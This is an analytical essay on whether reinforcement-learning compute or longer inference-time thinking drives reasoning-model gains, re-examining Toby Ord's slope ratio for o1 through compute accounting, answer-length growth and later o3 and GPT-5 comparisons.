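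Such differences affect the slope only if the conversion factor changes during training. GPU-hours include time that chips spend waiting, so if the chips wait more towards the end of a run, the run covers more decades of GPU-hours than of arithmetic. A count of training steps could differ even more from compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta reports the training gains of its Muse Spark model against RL steps. If OpenAI had done the same, and o1's answers had lengthened in proportion to the steps, the two decades on the axis would be four decades of compute and *r* would be 3.6. This is a remote possibility, because OpenAI labels the axis "compute".

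### Uncounted starting compute

Compute missing from the start of the count is harder to dismiss. Suppose o1 had already had some reasoning training when OpenAI began counting. If *x* is the compute on the axis and *c* is the uncounted compute, the true compute is *x* + *c*.

If the leftmost dot is at *x* = 1, the rightmost is at *x* = 100, and *c* equals the leftmost value, true compute grows from 2 to 101, a factor of about 50 instead of 100. The 33-point rise then spans 1.7 decades of compute, so the training slope is 19.4 points per decade instead of 16.5, and *r* falls to 1.5. The table shows results for other values of *c*.

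| Uncounted compute, as a multiple of the leftmost dot | True growth in compute | Decades | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 91 times | 1.96 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 50 times | 1.70 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 times | 1.00 | 0.9 |

The omission distorts the early part of the curve most. With *c* = 1, the first tenfold increase on the axis, from 1 to 10, is an actual increase from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5. The second, from 10 to 100, is an actual increase from 11 to 101, a factor of 9.2, which is close to tenfold.

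This gives a weak test of how much OpenAI could have left out. If accuracy rose in a straight line against the logarithm of *x* + *c*, the plotted dots would rise slowly at first and then more steeply. The right-hand end would be about twice as steep as the left with *c* = 1, and about ten times as steep with *c* = 10. OpenAI's dots form a nearly straight row, so a large omission is possible only if the true curve flattens by about the right amount to offset this steepening. Some flattening is plausible on an S-shaped curve, so *c* = 1 remains a reasonable possibility, but *c* = 10 would require quite a coincidence.

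A compute count could start partway through training. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI resumed RL from the finished o1 to prepare a model for a 2024 programming olympiad. A chart of that second stage alone would leave out all of o1's RL compute. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o1 had a similar earlier stage.

Uncounted compute has distorted an influential scaling law before. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated how quickly the best size for a language model grows with its pre-training compute, but left out the compute used by the model's final layer. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found that this undercounts compute by roughly 10% for larger models but roughly 90% for the smallest. Adding the missing compute to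 a reproduction of the law lowered the recommended increase in model size for ten times more compute from about 6.8 times to 5.1 times.

### One run or many

Testing checkpoints from one long training run takes less compute than training a separate model for each budget, with settings chosen for that budget. But a checkpoint can perform worse than a model trained specifically for the same smaller budget would have.

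The main reason is that developers plan a training run around its intended length. For instance, they usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, as the run nears its end. A checkpoint from the middle of the run lacks the benefit of this final phase, which a model trained to stop at that point would have had.

Researchers once blamed this effect for a serious mistake in how to divide pre-training compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule, set for 250,000 steps, for all their runs. Their results implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times more data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued that measurements from partway through a long schedule made short training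 look less effective than it was. They recommended increasing model size and data by the same factor, about 3.2 times each. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and outperformed it across a wide range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the allocation but mostly wrong about why the two studies disagreed. Porian and colleagues removed the differences between the studies one at a time and found that matching the learning-rate schedule to each budget closed little of the gap. The final layer's compute explained much of the gap, as did a warm-up (the starting phase in which the learning rate rises) that was too long for small models. Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size removed the rest.

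The warning about checkpoints still holds after this correction, because settings that suited a large budget hurt results at small ones. Porian and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate substantially improved the models, though it barely changed the recommended allocation. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) likewise warns that models perform below their potential without a final cooldown of the learning rate.

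RL has a similar problem. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on a model's answers from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but eventually did better. Larger batches of problems had the same effect. A developer who wants the best final model would choose these settings and accept weaker early checkpoints.

If every checkpoint fell short by the same number of points, the line would be lower but have the same slope. The shortfall is probably larger at the start, because the settings suit the end of the run. In that case, the training chart is too steep and *r* is too low. For example, if a run tuned to the leftmost budget would have scored 38% instead of 33%, the rise would be 28 points and *r* would be 2.1.

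OpenAI's dots are probably checkpoints from a single run. The website's text description of the image refers to o1's accuracy "during training", and plotting checkpoints is common in RL research. Khatri and colleagues tested their models every 100 steps, in runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours, and Cheng and colleagues also drew their curves from single runs. But this evidence is not conclusive, and the compute required doesn't rule out separate runs. Ten runs spaced evenly on a log scale over a hundredfold range of compute would together use only about 2.5 times as much as the largest one.

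Dots from a single run also share that run's random variation, so a smooth row of them is little evidence that a second run would have had the same slope. Khatri and colleagues repeated one of their runs three times and estimated a margin of error of ±2 percentage points on the final ceiling. An error of that size in the training chart's rise would put *r* anywhere from 1.7 to 1.9.

### Tokens, operations or time

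On the inference axis, "time spent thinking" could mean reasoning tokens, arithmetic operations or elapsed time. For short answers, counting tokens is almost equivalent to counting operations, because every token takes about the same amount of arithmetic. In long answers, operations grow faster than tokens, because attention, the part of the model that relates each new token to all the earlier ones, takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer.

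Kaplan and colleagues give a formula for the operations per token. Multiplied by the length of the answer, it becomes

operations ≈ 2*NT* × (1 + *T* / 12*d*)

where *T* is the number of tokens, *N* is the number of parameters and *d* is the model's width, meaning how many numbers it uses internally to represent a token. As long as *T* is much smaller than 12*d*, operations grow in proportion to tokens. Once *T* is much larger, they grow with the square of the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore the second term because they mostly worked with texts of 1,024 tokens and models far wider than the 85 or so at which it starts to matter.

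OpenAI has not published o1's width, so the table uses an assumed width of 5,000. At that width, attention doubles the number of operations needed for an answer when it reaches 60,000 tokens. The table also converts the two decades on the inference chart to operations, on the assumption that they are decades of tokens.

| Range of answer lengths | Increase in operations | Inference slope, points per decade | *r* |
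|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 tokens | 116 times | 29 | 1.8 |
| 300 to 30,000 tokens | 149 times | 28 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 tokens | 262 times | 25 | 1.5 |

The Vals AI figure of about 11,000 tokens per test for o1 is closest to the first row, though OpenAI's maximal setting may have allowed much longer answers. On this evidence, confusing tokens with operations would probably change *r* by at most 0.1 or 0.2. If the axis already shows operations, *r* needs no correction.

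But arithmetic may be the wrong thing to count. *Kinetics* (2025) concludes that the resources needed for long thinking depend mainly on attention, not on the number of parameters. One reason is that memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch stored data, is harder and more expensive to increase than its capacity for arithmetic. The paper proposes sparse attention, in which each new token draws on only part of the earlier text. With sparse attention, the number of operations would be closer to proportional to the number of tokens, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether o1 uses it.

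Elapsed time could grow faster or slower than operations. If o1 explored several lines of thought in parallel, operations would grow faster than time, and *r* measured in operations would be lower than it appears on the chart. If long answers left chips waiting for data, time would grow faster, and *r* would be higher.

### One answer, but an unknown way of thinking longer

The dots on the inference chart are labeled "pass@1", and OpenAI reports majority votes separately, so the dots do not show votes over a growing number of attempts. OpenAI's published scores also suggest this. A vote over 64 attempts uses 64 times as much compute as a single attempt, or 1.8 decades more, and it raised o1-preview's score from 44.6% to 56.7%. That is less than 7 points per decade, compared with 30 on the inference chart. If voting were the only way to use more inference compute, *r* would be about 0.4 and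 RL would be the better route.

The label doesn't specify how OpenAI varied o1's thinking time. If OpenAI cut the model off early, as Khatri and colleagues did by inserting a sentence saying time was up, the dots for short thinking times may be too low and the inference chart's slope too steep. If the first dot were at 25% instead of 20%, *r* would fall to 1.7.

OpenAI may instead have sorted o1's answers by length. It did something similar with o3 on the olympiad problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes submitting the 50 answers, out of 1,024, that used the most test-time compute. Sorting by length could make the inference line steeper or shallower, because length also depends on how difficult a question is for the model.

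The table starts from Ord's accuracy readings, which give an *r* of 1.8, and changes one assumption at a time. Each value of *r* compares total RL compute with total inference compute, both measured in arithmetic operations.

| What OpenAI may have plotted | *r* | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Training axis** | | |
| All RL compute, in units proportional to operations | 1.8 | No change |
| RL and pre-training compute, with pre-training as 90% of the first dot (very unlikely) | 2.7 | Higher |
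| RL compute, leaving out earlier reasoning training equal to the first dot | 1.5 | Lower |
| Training steps, with answers lengthening in proportion (unlikely) | 3.6 | Higher |
| Checkpoints of one run, with the first dot 5 points below a tuned run | 2.1 | Higher |
| **Inference axis** | | |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.8 | No change |
| Tokens, with answers of up to 30,000 | 1.7 | Lower |
| Tokens, with answers of up to 100,000 | 1.5 | Lower |
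| Elapsed time | Unknown | Either |
| Interrupted thinking, with the first dot 5 points too low | 1.7 | Lower |
| Answers sorted by length | Unknown | Either |
| Majority votes (ruled out by the pass@1 label) | – | – |

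## Does the training chart separate better training from longer thinking?

The training chart probably doesn't separate better training from longer thinking. RL usually makes a model reason better and write more before it answers. If o1's answers grew longer during training, part of the rise on the training chart came from longer thinking, which is what the inference chart measures. The training slope would then overstate how much RL helps when thinking time is held fixed.

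OpenAI's description of the training fits both better reasoning and longer thinking. OpenAI says o1 learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when the current one fails. Choosing a better first step could raise accuracy without extra tokens, but checking work and starting again use more tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether better training or longer thinking matters more. Ord has mostly treated RL as a way of making longer chains of thought useful. Ord reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, objected that RL makes models much better even when they use the same number of tokens. Josh You expected the growth in token use to be a one-off, with later gains coming from RL itself.

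### Accuracy as a surface

Accuracy depends on RL compute, *R*, and on how much the model thinks, *T*. The inference chart shows the effect of *T* alone, because every dot comes from the same finished model. The training chart shows the effect of *R* alone only if the model thought for equally long at every dot. If its answers were getting longer during training, *T* increased along with *R*, and some of the gain in accuracy came from longer thinking.

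The simplest surface of this kind is a tilted plane on logarithmic scales:

accuracy = *a* + β × log₁₀(*R*) + γ × log₁₀(*T*)

Here β is the gain per decade of RL compute at a fixed answer length, and γ is the gain per decade of thinking, which is the inference slope. Suppose that answers lengthen by *g* decades for every decade of RL compute. One decade along the training chart then adds β directly and *g* × γ through longer answers, so the training slope, *b*, is

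*b* = β + *g* × γ

Ord's readings give a *b* of 16.5 and a γ of 30, but we also need *g* to find β. The last column of the table is for a company that uses 1,000 units of inference compute, increases its RL compute tenfold and wants to keep the same accuracy.

| *g* | Growth in answer length across the training chart | β | Points of the 33-point rise due to longer answers | Inference compute the company still needs |
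|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 16.5 | 0 | 282 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 9 | 15 | 501 |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 1.5 | 30 | 891 |

Under Ord's rule that ten times more RL has about the same effect as three times more inference, the last figure would be 316. That is close to the value in the first row, so the rule estimates savings well only if answers barely lengthened. With a *g* of 0.5, most of the saving disappears, because the RL improves accuracy mainly by making the model write more.

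The formula also gives an upper bound on *g*. RL on mathematics is unlikely to have made o1 worse at AIME for the same amount of thinking, so β should not be negative, and *g* can be at most 16.5 / 30, or 0.55. Over the two decades of the training chart, answers could therefore have become at most about 13 times longer.

All of this assumes that γ is the same for every checkpoint. Early checkpoints may gain less from long thinking because they have not yet learned to use it. Longer answers would then explain less of the rise than the table suggests.

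### How quickly answers lengthen

OpenAI has not published the length of o1's answers during training, so the evidence must come from other models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) plots the average length of R1-Zero's answers to its training questions over a run of 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over the run, R1-Zero's pass@1 score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

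The paper's text gives length only vaguely, as "hundreds to thousands of tokens". Ord reads the chart as a roughly linear rise from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, or about one extra token per step.

Assuming that answer length rose linearly between those two values gives an estimate of *g*. By about step 500, the model would have written 1% of its total tokens through step 8,000, and its answers would average about 1,000 tokens. From then to step 8,000, total tokens grew a hundredfold (two decades) and answers became almost nine times longer (0.94 decades). If compute is proportional to tokens, *g* is about 0.47, and β for o1 would be only 2.4 points per decade.

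But R1-Zero may be a poor guide to o1. DeepSeek started RL directly from a pre-trained model, without first training it on examples of long reasoning, so its answers could get much longer during RL. If o1 started with longer answers, its *g* could have been much lower.

Raising the cap on answer length also contributed to the growth in thinking, although the *Nature* version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), attributes the growth to "intrinsic adaptation" alone. DeepSeek doubled the cap from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped. Accuracy rose with very little extra training, so the gain looks like an effect of length, though part of it may simply be that fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion.

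Length probably cannot explain all of R1-Zero's improvement. At o1's rate of 30 points per decade, a rise of 62 points would take about 2.1 decades of extra length, from 500 tokens to about 60,000. With answers capped at 65,536 tokens, the average could reach 60,000 only if nearly every answer came close to the cap. R1-Zero may have had a steeper inference slope than o1, but it seems more likely that RL also improved its reasoning at a given length.

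Other training runs suggest that *g* changes over time and depends on the developer's choices. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, describes two runs in which answer length levelled off:

| Run | Cap on answer length | Length at which answers settled |
|---|---|---|
| Light-R1 | 24,000 tokens | About 9,000 tokens |
| DAPO | 16,000 tokens | About 5,000 tokens |

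Once length stops changing, *g* is zero and β accounts for any further improvement. A third project, DeepScaleR, raised its token cap from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000, and performance improved each time.

The dots on o1's training chart form a nearly straight line, which is weak evidence that answers either lengthened steadily throughout or never lengthened much. If they had lengthened with a *g* of 0.5 over the first decade of RL compute and then stopped, the slope would have dropped from 16.5 points per decade to 1.5.

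### Accuracy and length at successive checkpoints

More recently, Zhang, Guo and colleagues measured reasoning length and accuracy together in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026). They trained a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model on competitive programming and tested it on 456 contest problems. Across successive checkpoints, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens. They regard this as a pattern in their own set-up, not a universal law.

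Such a line looks like an inference curve, but each dot comes from a model with more training than the last. It follows the north-east path on the map, so its slope per decade of length is

*b* / *g* = γ + β / *g*

This line's slope equals the inference slope only if β is zero. With o1's figures and a *g* of 0.25, accuracy along the line would rise 66 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, more than twice what the finished model gains by thinking longer. We could therefore find β by comparing the two slopes. OpenAI could do this for o1 with one more number for each training dot, the average answer length.

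Two changes to the training show that a developer can improve accuracy without relying only on longer answers. In one, Zhang and colleagues used RL to teach the model to judge whether a proposed solution was correct before training it to write solutions. With answers of about 70,000 tokens, it solved about 38% of the problems, while a model trained only to write solutions solved 33% with answers of roughly the same length.

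The researchers also changed the reward. Under the fixed cap, a correct answer earned full reward just below 90,000 tokens and nothing just above. The new reward starts to shrink at 60,000 tokens and reaches zero at 90,000. Accuracy then rose more for each increase in length.

Longer answers are not always more accurate. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes rewarding a small model for writing longer answers to visual problems. Its answers became much longer, but its accuracy hardly changed. In other runs without that reward, accuracy improved while answers became shorter. In those runs *g* was negative, so if longer answers help at all, the training slope understates the benefit of training at a fixed length. The model is far smaller than o1 and started from a version already trained to follow instructions, but the result is a reason not to assume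 that every extra token helps.

### A comparison at equal length

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two effects using two Anthropic models. One was Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and the other was the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumed Anthropic had built Sonnet 3.7 from.

Ord plotted the reasoning model's accuracy against the number of tokens it generated and extended the line back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that length is the gain at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers, up to 30 times longer.

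| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had analysed the same data and attributed about half of the gain to RL and half to longer thinking. They credited RL with the improvement that remained with the reasoning model's thinking mode off. But even then, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so their figure for RL includes some of the gain from longer thinking, which Ord's method corrects for.

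The mock AIME result is very close to the bottom row of the earlier table, where longer answers account for 30 of o1's 33 points. But Ord's comparison covers the whole change from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, while o1's training chart starts with a model that already scores 33%, far more than GPT-4o. Ord also notes that a straight line probably exaggerates the effect of length when scores are close to zero, though longer thinking still had the larger share when he used curved lines.

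A developer deciding whether to do more RL needs to know how it would affect a model that already reasons well. Ord thought that ten times more RL would move the inference line up or to the left and might change its slope, but he could not measure this from public data. His later comparison of o1 and o3 at equal token counts suggests a much larger β, about 15, though this estimate also reflects any other improvements OpenAI made between the two models.

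### How longer answers halve the slope

Longer answers also make training more expensive, which flattens the line on the training chart. Suppose that answer length is proportional to the number of training steps completed. If the first step takes one unit of compute, the second takes two and the third takes three. The total after *S* steps is

*C* = 1 + 2 + 3 + … + *S* ≈ *S*² / 2

Taking logarithms gives

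log₁₀(*C*) ≈ 2 × log₁₀(*S*) − 0.3

One hundred times more compute therefore allows only ten times more steps, so a straight line plotted against compute has half the slope it would have if plotted against steps. Answer length grows in proportion to *S*, and *S* grows with the square root of *C*, so the same assumption gives a *g* of 0.5.

Putting this into the formula for the surface gives a possible simple explanation of Ord's ratio. Suppose RL taught o1 to write longer answers but did not improve its accuracy at a fixed length. Then β would be zero, *b* would be half of γ, and the slope ratio, *r*, would be exactly 2. RL would look half as effective as inference on a logarithmic scale because each tenfold increase in length required a hundredfold increase in training compute. Ord's unrounded readings give an *r* of 1.8 and a β of 1.5.

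More generally, if length grows as *S* to the power *k*, compute grows as *S* to the power *k* + 1. The slope against compute is then the slope against steps divided by *k* + 1, and *g* is *k* / (*k* + 1). For example, if length grows with the square root of the number of steps, *k* is 0.5, the slope against compute is a third lower than the slope against steps, and *g* is 0.33. For o1, β would be 6.5 in this case.

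The slope flattens further once answers are so long that most of the compute goes to attention, which grows with the square of answer length. If length is proportional to the number of steps, total compute then grows with the cube of the number of steps, so the slope falls to a third and *g* is again 0.33. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when their answers averaged about 100,000 tokens. One training step took about four hours on 256 A100 chips, which they considered too expensive to push much further.

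### The argument from information

Ord originally connected the shallow slope to how little a model learns from each answer in RL. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that pre-training gives the model feedback on every token, while RL typically gives it one reward at the end of a long answer, often just for success or failure. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, even if the answer is 10,000 tokens long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that the move to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

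The objection that a constant disadvantage cannot tilt the line came from a reader whom Ord addressed as Jacob. Jacob also suggested three reasons why RL might yield less information per unit of compute as training goes on:

- **Rising accuracy.** A right-or-wrong reward is most informative when the model succeeds half the time, and it becomes less informative as success approaches 100%. Jacob was not sure that this affects RL more than pre-training.
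- **Longer answers.** If the model gets one reward per answer, doubling the length of the answer halves the information per token.
- **Overfitting.** The model may keep improving on its training questions in ways that help less and less on the benchmark. Better and more varied questions would reduce this problem.

If the training questions were about as hard for the model as AIME, rising accuracy can explain almost nothing on o1's chart, because the information in each reward barely changes. A reward carries 0.91 bits when the model succeeds 33% of the time, 1 bit at 50% and 0.92 bits at 66%. Nobody outside OpenAI can check for overfitting without knowing the training questions. Longer answers are therefore the easiest of the three causes to support with evidence.

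Ord replied that he had only meant to draw a loose connection between two large inefficiencies. He used DeepSeek's chart to work out that growth in answer length would halve the slope, but warned that he had not checked the reasoning carefully. Jacob agreed with the calculation and gave the general rule for other rates of growth.

They still differed on how RL compares with pre-training. Ord's conversion from pre-training to RL uses a power of 3, which he got by multiplying two estimates. He estimated that, for the same gain, RL needs 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference, and inference needs 1.5 times as many as pre-training. Answers getting longer during training can explain the 2 but not the 1.5. Jacob guessed a power of 1.5 to 2, and thought it might be closer to 1 in training runs that keep answers at a fixed length.

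Jacob also expected the gap to narrow. RL compute was so cheap at first that developers could increase it much faster than their supply of good training questions. As compute becomes a larger expense, it makes more sense to pay for better questions and to control answer length. One such control, ByteDance's gradually shrinking reward, improved the trade-off between length and accuracy.

A more basic weakness of predicting progress by counting bits is that a bit about which strategies work may improve a model far more than a bit about which word comes next. Another reader guessed that RL might supply only a millionth of the information stored in o3, yet o3 is clearly much more than a millionth better than GPT-4o. The information argument gives a good reason to expect RL to take a lot of compute, but we can't use it to predict the size of the slope.

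### Whether extra inference can replace RL

Ord's exchange rates treat RL and inference as substitutes. Another reader objected that extra inference eventually stops helping, and that RL raises the performance level at which this happens. As an example, the reader argued that GPT-5 would still be far better than GPT-4 if both had a very large amount of inference compute, so the two models are not approaching the same limit. But GPT-5 and GPT-4 differ in more than RL, so the example doesn't isolate RL's effect.

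The reader asked Ord whether he really expected his rule to hold for Grok 4, which probably had at least 10,000 times more RL than an early version of the same model. By the rule, the early version should match Grok 4's performance if given 100 times more inference.

On a tilted plane, longer thinking could always make up for less RL, because every line keeps rising. A real surface must flatten out somewhere, and if it flattens at a lower accuracy for models with less RL, those models can't reach some scores however long they think. No exchange rate exists for those scores, so *r* applies only where both lines are still rising.

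Ord did not answer the question about Grok 4 directly. He agreed that RL makes longer thinking productive and said that most of RL's benefit came from this. But the developer must then pay for the longer thinking every time someone uses the model, so RL does not avoid rising inference costs.

The reader replied that models that think for longer could do more valuable work, and customers would pay more for it. Ord doubted that ordinary users would pay enough more. Many pay about $1 a day, and 1,000 times more inference would raise that to about $1,000 a day. He thought such an increase was more plausible for industrial uses such as programming, but was sceptical there too. Epoch AI's point about falling prices weakens Ord's objection somewhat, since a cost that recurs with every answer may still fall each year.

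Ord's reply is a good argument about who pays, but it does not answer the objection. If RL is valuable mainly because it makes long thinking useful, the two kinds of compute are complements, and a developer cannot replace one with the other indefinitely.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on this question. They let three checkpoints attempt each problem up to 256 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

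| Checkpoint | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 57–59% |
| After RL on judging solutions | 26% | 57–59% |
| After further RL on writing solutions | 38% | 73% |

RL on judging solutions helped when the model had one attempt, but the advantage disappeared with 256 attempts, so extra inference could replace that training. RL on writing solutions gave an advantage at every token budget the researchers tested, which supports the reader's objection.

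This does not prove a permanent ceiling. Going from one attempt to 256 raised the model's score by about 38 points before RL and 35 points after it, so the gap stayed fairly steady and more attempts might still have closed it. The test also assumes a perfect way to pick out the correct attempt, which o1 would not have when answering a single exam question. The researchers contrast their result with an earlier study of mathematics, in which RL did not extend the range of problems a model could solve. AIME is a mathematics exam, so that study may be the closer guide to o1.

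The point where more inference compute stops helping also depends on how the model uses it. In another experiment, one of the ByteDance models repeatedly checked and revised its own solutions. Its score rose from 34% with about 60,000 tokens to 49% with 160,000 and 55% with 500,000, then levelled off. Running 16 of these processes in parallel raised the score to 61% but took 7.6 million tokens. The slope fell from about 35 points per tenfold increase in tokens to 12 and then 5.

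The researchers had trained this model on the full cycle of writing, checking and revising. Another version, which had learned to write and check solutions separately, started four points ahead at about 65,000 tokens. The full-cycle model caught up at around two million tokens and finished slightly ahead, 61% to 60%. The better training method depended on the inference budget, so β can change sign as answers get longer.

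### A cross-check between the two panels

If both o1 charts show the same finished model taking the same exam, the last dot on the training chart must also correspond to a point on the inference line. That point would be another clue to how long the model thought in the training chart's tests.

On Ord's readings, the training chart ends at about 66% and the inference chart at about 80%. At 30 points per decade of compute, that 14-point difference is 0.47 of a decade. The finished model would therefore have used about a third as much inference compute on the training chart as at the top of the inference chart. If reading errors put the true difference at 11 or 17 points, the fraction would be 43% or 27%, respectively.

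The same method works for the start of the training chart. The finished model could score 33% with about 2.7 times the inference compute of the lowest dot on the inference chart, and would need about 13 times that amount to reach 66%. If the first checkpoint was no better than the finished model at the same inference compute, it must have used at least about a thirteenth as much as the last checkpoint, which restates the earlier limit on *g*. Longer thinking explains the entire rise if the first checkpoint used only that minimum, and RL explains all of it if the first checkpoint used as much as the last.

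These figures hold only if the last training dot is the finished model, both panels use the same exam papers, and thinking for longer means the same thing in each. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of these assumptions. If the top of the inference line were o1's published score of 74.4% instead of 80%, the model in the training chart would have had about half of the maximum inference compute, not a third.

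## Do later charts and other models show the same ratio?

Later evidence mostly agrees with Ord's ratio of about 2, but much of it comes from the same company and the same kind of exam, and some of it from the same model. The training slope reappears in a chart OpenAI showed seven months later. The inference slope reappears on some tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, but not on others. Comparisons of successive OpenAI models also seem to confirm the ratio, but they measure something slightly different.

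### The o3 launch chart

OpenAI's launch video for o3, in April 2025, showed a chart of AIME accuracy against training compute for both o1 and o3. Ord reads it as a rise from about 26% to 88% over four decades of compute, three from o1's training and one from o3's. That is 15.5 points per decade, compared with 16.5 on the original chart. With o1's inference slope of 30, *r* would be 1.9.

The two training slopes are not independent. o1 accounts for three of the four tenfold increases in compute, and some of the dots in the two charts may represent the same checkpoints. If OpenAI counted compute in an unusual way, it probably did so in both charts.

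On a straight line from 26% to 88%, o1 would climb from about 42% to 73% over its last two tenfold increases in compute. In the original chart, it climbs from 33% to 66%, so the slope is similar but the new line is about eight points higher. The difference could be due to the new chart's use of another version of the AIME benchmark, or to longer thinking during the tests.

The wider range does help with an earlier worry, that OpenAI left some of o1's reasoning training out of the count. Suppose the missing compute equals the compute at the leftmost dot of the original chart, and both charts put the finished o1 at the same amount of compute. The new chart starts at a tenth of the original's lowest value, where the missing compute would be ten times the counted compute. The first tenfold increase on the axis would then raise the true total only 1.8 times, so the dots should hardly rise at first.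 Ord finds one steady slope instead, which makes an omission of that size less likely.

Only the last decade, from o1 to o3, is new evidence about training. It would be a clean test if OpenAI had changed nothing except the amount of RL compute, but it changed several other things:

- **Skills.** OpenAI used RL to teach o3 when and how to use tools, and o3 can also reason with images. Compute spent on these skills may do little for AIME, which would make the slope too shallow.
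- **The starting model.** Epoch AI considers it very possible that o3 was built on GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. A better starting point would make the slope too steep.
- **Thinking time.** OpenAI says it increased both training compute and "inference-time reasoning" by another order of magnitude.

The last of these could matter most. At o1's rate of 30 points per decade, ten times more thinking would take the model from 73% to 100% without any better training. The chart rises only about 15 points in that decade, so either o3 didn't use nearly ten times more thinking in these tests or the extra thinking had stopped helping. o3 probably didn't use tools in these tests, since the chart ends at 88% and o3 scored 98.4% on AIME 2025 with a Python interpreter.

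Even the name "o3" is ambiguous. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the o3 released in April was a different model from the preview ARC Prize tested in December. The presenters did not explain the chart, so it is unclear which model its last dots describe.

### o1 and o3 at equal length

OpenAI's written announcement also compares o1 and o3 at several levels of thinking. Ord finds that o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens. Since o3 had about ten times more RL compute, this fits his first rule, that ten times more RL is worth about three times more inference.

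But the rule came from the training chart, where answers may have been getting longer. The new comparison holds length fixed, so it measures β, the gain from RL at a given amount of thinking. A factor of three is 0.48 decades, which at 30 points per decade of inference gives a β of about 14.

If β is 14 and the training slope is 15.5, longer answers account for only about one point of the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Answers would then have grown by just 10% per tenfold increase, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote about three times more. Such slow growth would also fit poorly with Ord's argument that RL helps mainly by making much longer chains of thought useful.

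A more likely explanation is that some of the threefold saving came from something other than RL compute. In his essay on Claude, Ord had warned that comparing released models inflates the apparent benefit of RL, because the comparison includes gains from every other source. The comparison of o1 and o3 has this problem.

It is also unclear whether the horizontal axis shows tokens or cost. Ord describes the comparison in terms of tokens, but OpenAI put it under the heading "Cost vs performance". Savings in tokens and in cost can differ a lot. Epoch AI reports that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took o4-mini 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 only 5 million that December. That is a ninefold saving in tokens but only about threefold in cost, because each GPT-5.2 token cost more. If o3's tokens were cheaper than o1's, a threefold saving in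 cost would be a smaller saving in tokens.

The table shows how β changes if only part of the saving comes from RL compute. It uses an inference slope of 30 and a training slope of 15.5. The third column is the exchange rate at fixed length, 30 divided by β.

| Token saving due to ten times more RL | β, points per decade | Decades of RL worth one decade of inference | Growth in answer length per decade of RL |
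|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 14 | 2.1 | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 9 | 3.3 | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 5.7 | 2.2 times |
| None | 0 | No amount is enough | 3.3 times |

Every row fits the o3 training chart equally well. The first row matches Ord's ratio. The others imply that, once the cost of longer answers is counted, RL is a much worse substitute for inference than the charts suggest. The last row is unlikely, because OpenAI says o3 outperforms o1 at equal latency and cost. This suggests that training improved the model at a given answer length, though part of that improvement may have come from a better starting model.

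### GPT-5 and the missing RL figure

Ord extends the comparison to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. He finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. He writes that this would fit the expected pattern if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL compute.

OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute. The tenfold increase is what Ord's rule would predict from the token saving, so it can't also be evidence for the rule. Almost any exchange rate would pass this test:

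| Assumed growth in RL compute from o3 to GPT-5 | Implied decades of RL per decade of inference |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 4.2 |

The token saving itself is well supported. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) says that GPT-5 outperforms o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens, a two- to fivefold reduction. The reduction would be somewhat larger at equal performance.

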